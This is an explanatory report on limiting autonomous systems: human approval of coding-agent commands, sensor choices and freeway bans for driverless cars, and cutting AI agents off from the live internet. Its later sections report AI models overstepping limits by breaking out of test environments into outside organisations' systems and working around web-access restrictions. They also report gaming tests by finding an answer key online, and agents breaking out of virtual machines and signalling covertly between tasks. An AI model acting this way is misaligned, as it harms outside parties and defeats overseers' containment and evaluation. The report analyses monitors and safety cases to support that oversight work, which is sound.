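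Other projects show a similar decline in human review. In open-source AI projects, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The rate was about 8 percentage points lower for requests with traces of AI, although that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Automated review doesn't necessarily help people keep up with the volume. Developers who used it found keeping up no easier, according to the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

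Some teams no longer try to understand all of their code. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team fully understands the program. One of its pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to *Level Up!*, the software company StrongDM goes further and forbids human review in its instructions to agents.

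### Whether the human adds safety

The time spent on approval is worthwhile only if people catch mistakes that would otherwise get through. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to the auto-mode classifier. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

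| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they grew used to the requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

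These results probably make human approval look worse than it is. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and a developer who might lose a month's work has more reason to read a command. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Its comparison of real sessions also favors auto mode, but this is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

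In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for anyone who checks every action. In both of its articles, it recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier therefore compares well with how people usually approve commands, but there is little evidence on how it compares with a careful expert.

Earlier experiments found that adding a person can make results worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was correct. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the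 time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In general, the combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and most of the tasks involved choosing an answer rather than supervising an agent. The difference matters because a person who can only veto commands cannot undo the classifier's correct blocks, so adding the veto never lets more dangerous commands through, provided that the classifier works as before. The losses are delay and the harmless commands that the person rejects.

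People and AI worked together much more successfully in a large medical trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast-screening image. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI first sorted half the women's images by risk. One radiologist read most of the images rated low risk, and two read those rated high risk. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

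Screening with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

The trial shows that less human reading, directed to the right images, can give better results than more reading spread evenly. It cannot show that the radiologists made the AI safer, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone. The radiologists helped if AI alone would have detected 77% of the cancers with as few false alarms, but they overruled some correct warnings if it would have detected 84%.

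It also shows that human checks can work when problems are rare, which casts doubt on rarity alone as an explanation for the testers' failure. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so radiologists in effect approve an even larger share of cases than Claude Code's users do, yet they still find most of the cancers. Radiologists have years of training and read images as their main task, while a permission request interrupts a programmer doing something else. Plan approval seems closer to what radiologists do, because the user gives one substantial decision their full attention, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of how many dangerous plans people catch.

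### Tools or agents

Researchers disagreed about how much autonomy AI needs long before coding agents existed. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools, which give advice and leave the acting to people. Branwen's first reason was that a tool has to wait for its user, so a company that lets its AI act directly will work faster and more cheaply than one that does not. The second was that a system that can choose its own experiments, data and calculations will learn more and solve harder problems than one that waits to be given them. A coding agent that can run a test and try again when it fails has this advantage over one that can only suggest code.

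Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford, took the opposite view in 2019. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from one agent with long-term goals. An AI service might design a hundred bridges and leave an engineer to choose one. Choosing takes much less time than designing, so leaving the choice to the engineer slows the work only a little. Shah and colleagues also think that bounded autonomy would sacrifice little value. Since powerful systems become harder for people to supervise unaided at machine speed and scale, they plan to use AI for much of the oversight.

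Under the 1/r formula, both sides could be right at different times. Suppose human decisions take 1% of the original working time. If AI does the rest 10 times faster, skipping those decisions makes the job about 1.1 times as fast. If AI does the rest 1,000 times faster, skipping them makes it about 11 times as fast. A delay that hardly matters with today's agents could become a serious disadvantage against a rival that uses faster agents and skips approval. The effect would be smaller if the job also had to wait for something else, such as a clinical trial or concrete curing.

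Much of the evidence from 2026 supports Branwen's view on approving single steps. Experienced users switch approval off, the company in He and colleagues' study reduced human review to gain speed, and Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison, so some of the difference may come from busier developers choosing auto mode.

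Limits on tasks and resources have lasted better than step-by-step approval. An agent that works all night in a sandbox on one assigned problem does so without asking for permission, but its autonomy is still bounded in Drexler's sense. Driverless cars similarly drive themselves and consult a remote helper only in difficult situations. In Anthropic's data, though, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and 73% of tool calls by Anthropic's customers' agents appeared to involve a person in some way. The doubling that He and colleagues recorded also happened at a company where developers, for the most part, still directed the agents.

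Those figures partly reflect habit. Anthropic found that users gave its agents less independence than the agents could handle. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. People were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, although mistakes are harder to spot in complex tasks.

The limits on resources are loosening too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. Anthropic's explanation is close to Branwen's argument. As agents learn to do the work of a person or a team, a company gives up more by holding them back, so it accepts the risk of a larger accident if it can make one unlikely enough.

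## Driverless cars with fewer sensors and restricted roads

A developer can limit a coding agent by choosing which files and servers it can reach, and a self-driving car by choosing which roads it may use and which sensors it carries. Closing a road to the car is an ordinary trade-off, since the car becomes less useful but has fewer chances to do harm. Removing a sensor, however, can make the car both less useful and more dangerous.

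### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of light. It lets a car read signs and recognise pedestrians, but it measures distance only indirectly and works poorly in darkness, glare and fog. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is moving. It works at night and in most weather, but *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that it gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a detailed three-dimensional picture by day or night, but rain, snow and fog scatter its light. A review, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), rates the three like this:

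| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision at night | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Performance in bad weather | Poor | Poor | Very good |
| Range | Moderate | Long | Very long |
| Accuracy of distances | Moderate | Very high | High |

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated the same traffic scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. In its model, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−αd) of its contrast in a camera image, where α is larger for thicker fog. Lidar light travels there and back, so its signal shrinks to e^(−2αd). In dense fog, with α = 0.06 per metre, a car 50 metres away keeps about 5% of its contrast and returns about 0.25% of the clear-air lidar signal. The lidar still detects the car if this signal is stronger than the light reflected by nearer droplets. Radar waves are at least 100 times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so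 fog barely affects them. Adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every fog density, although the simulation left fog out of the radar data because the effect is so small.

The distance at which a car detects obstacles limits how fast it can safely drive. Suppose a car reacts in half a second and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops in 0.5v + v²/14 metres. It can stop within 100 metres from about 76 mph, but within 60 metres only from about 57 mph. If removing a sensor shortens the detection distance from 100 metres to 60, the designers must either lower the top speed by about 19 mph or accept more crashes at the same speed.

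### Tesla without radar

In May 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built for the US and relied on cameras instead. According to Engadget's *NHTSA pulls driver assist designations for 'Tesla Vision' cars*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that improved image processing had made cameras the better option. But Tesla temporarily limited three functions on the new cars:

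- Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, worked only up to 75 mph and with a longer minimum following distance. PiunikaWeb (2021) gives the earlier limit as 90 mph.
- Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, might not work.
- Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, might not work either.

The first two limits reduced what the car could do for its driver. The third affected a safety function, so it somewhat reduced safety as well as performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also withdrew the designations that tell buyers which driver-assistance features a car has.

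Much of the loss was temporary. When Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, it initially limited Autosteer to 80 mph in those cars, according to Motor Authority. ArenaEV reports that a later update raised the 75 mph limit to 85 mph and included Smart Summon. The same update switched off the radar in older cars. Few drivers would notice the remaining 5 mph reduction, because 85 mph is above almost every US speed limit.

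The restored functions don't show whether the cars are as safe as they would have been with radar. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. The agency cited four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Cameras work badly in these conditions, but determining whether radar would have made a difference would require a crash count for similar cars that had it.

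Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat to supervise. Its safety record is hard to judge because US companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, volunteers its driverless mileage.

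### Comparisons with and without a sensor

To isolate a sensor's value, researchers need to compare the same system with and without it on the same roads. *CORAL* (2026) did this in a driving simulator. The full version of its driving program reached its destination in 99 of 100 trips, and a version trained without lidar in 98. Lidar may still be useful. The program also received other information, including signals about traffic rules, and according to the paper, measuring lidar's value would require trips that the car cannot complete without it. The test was also small. The version without lidar would have had to fail about eight times, compared with once for the full version, for the difference to be statistically significant.

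The loss is larger in tests of perception, which measure how well a system locates objects rather than how well it drives. The system in *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) achieved 92.1% of the detection performance of lidar-based systems, and 85.1% of their performance at labelling each part of the scene. Most of the remaining gap was in judging distances, especially to faraway objects and in bad conditions. According to the paper, the camera system's hardware costs $2,000 to $5,000, compared with $15,000 to $85,000 for lidar and cameras together, but the camera system has a range of only 50 to 60 metres.

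The 92.1% figure is an average, so the loss could be much larger on foggy nights, which would matter for a car that has to drive in all weather. *OctoSense* (2026) compares multi-sensor models with camera-only models, including camera-only versions of its own design, by day and by night. It concludes that other sensors provide information that camera-only models cannot recover.

An extra sensor can also make detection worse, because a trained system may not learn when to ignore it. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added cameras to two systems that already combined lidar and radar, using recordings from real roads. The cameras helped in normal weather, but in bad weather they helped little or made detection worse, because snow and rain covered parts of the images. Park and colleagues then trained the system to estimate which parts of each image it could trust. This version consistently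 beat the systems without cameras, by up to 7.4 points on a standard accuracy score.

That result gives some support to the idea that a car may do better with fewer sensors, since removing a sensor can be better than combining its data badly with data from the others. But it also shows that, with better engineering, the same sensor can help.

### Waymo's crash record

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts Tesla's 8 to 11 exterior cameras with Waymo's combination of cameras, lidar and radar. It describes newer Teslas' perception as based on vision alone, but also lists a radar among their sensors. Waymo maps an area in detail before offering rides there, and its cars drive only within mapped areas. In unclear situations, such as a blocked lane, a car can request guidance from a remote employee while it continues to control its own steering and brakes.

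By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

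Waymo calculates the first row as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault, from its mandatory reports to NHTSA.
2. It uses police and traffic records from the same counties to find how often human-driven passenger vehicles have such crashes per mile, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police records.
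4. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city.

Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and a car has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind.

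Waymo acknowledges that no comparison with human drivers is perfect. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo would like to adjust for the time of day, but lacks the data on human driving to do so. The cities also get little snow, so the comparison includes little driving in one of the conditions where sensors work worst.

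The independent study by IIHS covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the cars had only 35% fewer reportable crashes, whereas Waymo's analysis gives 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts may also contribute to the gap.

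Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the study and stresses how hard the data on driverless cars are to sort through. The IIHS researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes an ordinary person would have told the police about, and they kept only 22% of the 736. But a few wrong judgements could not reverse the result, because Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes, instead of 64, to match the human rate of 4.06 per million miles given by Smart Cities Dive. IIHS itself worries that the current reporting system is too poor to monitor driverless cars as their numbers grow.

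Neither study shows how much of Waymo's record is due to lidar and radar. Waymo and Tesla also differ in their software, maps, service areas and use of remote helpers. Most Teslas that drive themselves have a supervising driver, who may prevent a crash, or may stop paying attention and fail to prevent one. To isolate the effect of lidar, Waymo would have to remove it from some of its cars and run them on the same streets as the rest, which would be hard to justify if the company expected more people to get hurt.

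### California's freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. It stopped all its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. In June, it described more than a dozen such cases in a federal recall report. The rides returned on 29 July after software updates (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*).

They lasted 15 weeks. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

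On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both passenger service and testing. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that on the same day Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere else.

Waymo's pause on freeway driving affects only some of its riders. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that riders who would normally take a freeway could face longer trips. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The pause has no effect in the other eight areas or on short trips across a city centre. The company still provides more than half a million trips a week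 on ordinary streets.

A 20-mile trip with 16 miles of freeway at 60 mph and 4 miles of streets at 20 mph takes 28 minutes. If the car has to drive all 20 miles on streets at 20 mph, the trip takes an hour. Each car can then complete fewer than half as many of these trips in a day, and some riders will probably choose a human driver instead.

The safety gained is harder to measure. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV was concerned about workers on foot, whom a car at freeway speed could easily kill. Waymo's crash statistics aren't enough to measure the gain, because the human figures used for comparison exclude freeways. The ban could also shift some of the danger elsewhere, because cars that avoid freeways meet more pedestrians and intersections, and riders who switch to human drivers may be more likely to crash.

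All the cars involved had cameras, lidar and radar. Good sensors do not remove the need for other limits, because a car can detect every traffic cone and still fail to recognize that the road is closed. The DMV has set no date for reopening the freeways and first wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it pays a driver for each test car on roads where it can no longer sell driverless rides.

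## AI agents cut off from the live internet

The web is both a sensor and an actuator for a software agent, which can use it to look up a train time or to buy the ticket. In a car, the cameras only take in information and the steering only acts, so designers can change one without changing the other. On the web, even looking something up is a small action, because the agent must send a request to someone else's computer before it receives a page. The address in that request can carry a message. If an agent searches a website for "Anna Smith salary", the site's owner learns what the agent was looking for. Some links also trigger an action when opened, such as cancelling a newsletter.

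In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a language model that answered questions by searching the live web. WebGPT could only send search queries and follow existing links. Its developers warned that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model discovered it. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low.

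### An old idea returns

Boxing means keeping an AI in a closed system with few or no connections to the outside. For years it was mainly a topic for thought experiments about machines far more intelligent than people. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a text conversation with a volunteer who had resolved not to let it out. That volunteer and the next one both let it out. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a perfectly sealed box would be useless because people could not observe what the AI inside was doing, and that observing it lets information out.

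Developers then moved away from boxing and connected their models to search engines, email and code, because customers wanted agents that could carry out tasks. Boxing returned in 2026 after agents acted on outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

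Containment failed for more ordinary reasons than the thought experiments had suggested. OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's four cases, somebody had left the internet connected by mistake. The British testers had connected it on purpose, which was their standard practice at the time.

The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) applies to hacking tests with live internet access and without the safeguards used in the public version of a model. Serious incidents were much rarer across Anthropic's work overall. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to hacking, and found no cases of similar severity beyond the four already known. Most of those agents probably had no internet connection, so the search does not measure how often connected agents would misbehave.

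### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The two companies tightened their rules in several steps during 2026.

| When | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Paused RL on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Paused some hacking tests and higher-risk training tasks, then made "no internet" the default for hacking tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one reached the internet during a training run |
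| 9 October | Anthropic | Suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations |
| 23 October | OpenAI | Announced that frontier training would use a saved copy of the web |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describe the August measures. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) describes the later ones. OpenAI intends to keep its rule until it has better safeguards. It can't yet isolate training completely, because some tests need outside connections to run and to let people monitor them.

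OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the new arrangement an "offline world". The training is still online training, because the model learns from fresh attempts. The rule does not apply to released products, so a customer's agent can still browse the live web. OpenAI makes this distinction partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

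### Days lost and the price of a copied web

OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year. That total counts the August pause in full, although smaller training runs and other research continued during it. It also leaves out delays after that pause ended, when the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold and many other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no figure in days or dollars.

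Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a programme that began in April, before it disclosed any of the incidents. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the average engineer spent three months on this work, the programme took about 37 person-years. Only part of that work went into isolating AI agents, since the programme also protected customer data and guarded against theft of the models.

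A copy of the web made for AI agents needs continual upkeep. The simplest kind is an archive. A program saves a large number of pages, and the agent's searches and page requests go to the archive instead of the live sites. This works well for encyclopaedias and news articles but badly for sites that respond to the user. An archived shop can't accept orders, and a shop with 20 on/off filters has more than a million possible results pages (2²⁰), which is too many to save in practice.

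For such tasks, developers can build working imitations. In 2023, researchers led by a group at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena, which includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site that run on the researchers' own computers. An agent can place an order there without making a real purchase. Someone has to build each site, fill it with believable data and reset it after every attempt. It takes less work to have a second language model invent the replies that a website or program would give, and Anthropic has tested models this way. Generating the replies takes computing power, and they can be inconsistent. For example, the second model might confirm an order and later report that it does not exist.

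Developers also have to test the isolation. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its strongest models attack the new system, according to Constantin. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each 100 billion would cost $1 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. Continuous monitoring probably costs more. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. But a company would want much of that monitoring whether or not its agents had a live connection.

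### Testing an agent on a copied web

Using a saved copy of the web improves some tests. Every model sees the same pages, so differences in scores can't come from sites changing between tests. The agent also can't look up the answers, provided the archive leaves them out. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which web-research test it was taking and found the answer key online.

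Without the live internet, other tests become less realistic. An agent that recognises an imitation may behave better than it would on the real web, or worse, because it believes that nothing it does can hurt anyone. That belief contributed to the 2026 incidents, in which testers had told the Claude models that their surroundings were simulated. When the models found evidence that the internet was real, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. A model that has practised only on imitations might make the same mistake more easily, although the incidents don't test this.

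Gaps in the archive can also cause trouble. If an agent needs a figure from a report that the archive lacks, a careful agent would say that it couldn't find the report, but Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area. It therefore asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the first instruction still applies, but the second is false and may lead the agent to believe that the sites it can reach are fake.

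### Scores with and without tools

The value of a live connection depends on the task. An agent needs one to give today's exchange rate but not to prove a theorem. Humanity's Last Exam lies between these extremes. It has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, and its makers tried to exclude any that a quick web search would answer. Developers often publish a model's scores both with and without tools. The table gives rounded scores for three models released in February 2026.

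| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 49% | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 51% | 7 points |

Tools reduced Opus 4.6's wrong answers by about a fifth, from 60% to 47%. Some of the gain comes from running code, which an isolated machine can also do, so web access alone accounts for less than the full difference in the table. It would help far more on questions about recent events. Anthropic and Google used different tools and settings, so the table is not evidence that Gemini depends less on the web.

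These scores measure what a finished model loses when its tools are taken away during use. Under OpenAI's rule, a model trains without live access and gets it back afterwards. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train two copies of a model in the same way, one on the live web and one on a saved copy, then test both on the live web. The gap could be much smaller than 13 points, because a model can learn to phrase a search, compare sources and notice contradictions from saved pages. It would probably be larger for booking a flight, where prices change between visits, pop-ups appear and the site may reject a form for no obvious reason.

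### Partial access

Developers can also choose something between a sealed machine and the open web.

| Access | What the agent can do | How harm could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Run code and exchange text with the system that runs the model | A flaw or mistake in the isolation |
| Saved web | Also search and read stored pages | The same |
| Read-only live web | Load current pages, but not log in or submit forms | Messages hidden in addresses, links that trigger actions |
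| Approved sites | Use a short list of live sites | Sites where anyone can post, or that pass requests on to other sites |
| Monitored live web | Do almost anything until a monitor intervenes | Actions that the monitor misses or catches too late |

A coding agent that needs the manual for a programming language loses little if it can read only that manual's website. A research assistant loses more, because the sites it will need can't be known in advance. Rules based on where data came from, like CaMeL's, could let such an assistant read widely and still prevent it from sending out private files.

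The middle rows depend on the agent staying within limits set by ordinary software, and capable agents are good at finding gaps in those limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on its web access. The effects were minimal, but the cases show that a rule that appears to grant read-only access can allow more in practice.

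The delay before someone intervenes is the important number in monitoring. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in that hour. Anthropic built a classifier for its hacking tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic still allows some outside testers to use the live internet, after working out with them whether the testers can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its instructions.

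### Arguing that an agent cannot do harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such arguments for decades. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide them into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects the two. One common claim is that the system is unable to do some harmful thing. For an agent in training, the argument could run as follows:

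1. To damage an outside computer, the agent must be able to send something to it.
2. The training machines have no route to outside computers. The evidence is an inspection of the network, failed escape attempts by strong models, and records of all traffic.
3. Therefore the agent cannot damage outside computers during training.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives, which are hard to verify. It applies equally to a well-behaved agent and one that would attack a hospital if it could. A similar argument can rest on missing skill, such as a model being too poor at hacking to break into anything, but it weakens as models improve. The argument from missing access can remain valid despite such improvement, as long as the barriers hold.

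The argument fails if the second step is false. In the four Claude incidents, the people involved and the model all had reason to treat the agent as offline. A safety case that cited the network plan as evidence would have been wrong, and only a check of the actual connection would have revealed the error. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

Failed escape attempts are useful but limited evidence that the barriers around an agent work. Suppose strong agents try to escape 1,000 times and never succeed. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, the probability of 1,000 failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true chance is probably below 0.3%. But it could easily be 0.1%, which would still produce about 100 escapes in 100,000 equally determined attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent in training is no more capable than the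 agents that tested the barriers, yet developers train new models to be more capable.

When OpenAI tested its own barriers by attacking them, Constantin reports, the agents broke out of some of the small virtual machines meant to hold them and found hidden ways to pass signals between separate tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, and the agents discovered no easy exit that its monitors would have missed. Because the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about, it has built several barriers so that the failure of one does not open a route to the internet. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but the second adds no protection against a software flaw that defeats both.

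A claim that a model lacks a skill can also be wrong because nobody has found the skill yet. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that its behaviour can change with a new prompt, further training or added tools. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that model has changed. A safety case therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a requirement to repeat the tests whenever the model gains a tool.

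Even a sound safety argument covers only the period of isolation. It no longer applies once a customer connects the finished model to the web, or a programmer copies code out of the isolated machine and runs it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, since the industry can't yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

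### Whether isolation is worth the loss

The case for isolation starts with the harm to outsiders, such as the owner of a website that an agent breaks into, who never agreed to take part. If isolation makes the agent slower or clumsier, the company that trains it bears the loss. Isolation may even save the company time. If using a saved copy of the web slows training by 1%, or 3.65 days a year, the company still comes out ahead if isolation prevents one 11-day pause every three years, even without counting the damage to outsiders. On this view, OpenAI lost some of the 25 days in 2026 because it had isolated its models too late.

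The argument against isolation is a practical version of Chalmers's point. People build agents to act in the world, so developers need to know how they behave there. An agent that never uses the live web before release will make its first real mistakes with customers, on many more computers than a test would have used. Isolation also doesn't fix the cause of the misbehaviour. Anthropic makes this point about both containment and monitoring, and traces part of the problem to training tasks that reward cheating.

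An experiment by Anthropic suggests that isolated tests can distinguish a badly trained model from a better one without risk to anyone outside. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating was possible. It then tested the model in a simulation, with another language model inventing the replies of websites and tools. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated companies. The version from before this training and several public Claude models did not behave nearly as badly. A good result in such a test is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a simulation, or fail only in situations that the simulation lacks.

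The evidence favours isolation more strongly for training than for testing. During training, an unfinished model makes a huge number of attempts, so a rare accident becomes likely, and the model can probably learn from saved pages most of what it would learn from the live web. A final test needs fewer attempts and more realism. A developer could test an agent first on a sealed machine, then on a few live sites whose owners have agreed, with a monitor that can block any action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly assigns sandboxes to the research stage and close monitoring to internal use, before the model reaches customers.

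## Language models trained on fixed data

Developers use "offline" for three different arrangements, each with its own argument for safety. In OpenAI's "offline world", for example, a model still learns from new attempts.

| Arrangement | Example | Why it might be safer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from records only | A driving system studies recordings of human drivers | It never tries a dangerous manoeuvre to see what happens |
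| Learning in a sealed simulator | A coding agent practises on an isolated machine | It has no chance to influence the people who judge real work, or to damage anything outside |
| Freezing the model after release | A chatbot keeps the same parameters until the next version | Its behaviour should stay as it was when developers tested it |

A company can choose one of these without the others. For example, it can train a model on millions of fresh attempts in a simulator and then freeze it. Of these choices, only learning from records is strictly offline training, and it usually reduces performance the most.

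### Actions that the records barely cover

Suppose a delivery company trains a robot on records of 100 trips. On 99 trips, a robot took the usual route and earned 10 on average. On the other, it took a shortcut that happened to be clear and earned 14. Roadworks usually block the shortcut, so its true average is 5. If the robot is trained to choose the route with the highest average in the records, it will take the shortcut every time and earn an average of 5 per trip instead of 10.

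A robot that learns online can make the same mistake but soon corrects it. If its next trip on the shortcut earns 4, its estimate falls from 14 to 9, and it goes back to the usual route. A robot that learns only from records never makes that trip, so it can't correct its estimate. Researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, which means that the trained policy takes actions and reaches situations that are rare or missing in its data.

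Errors spread when a task has several steps. A common method, Q-learning, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

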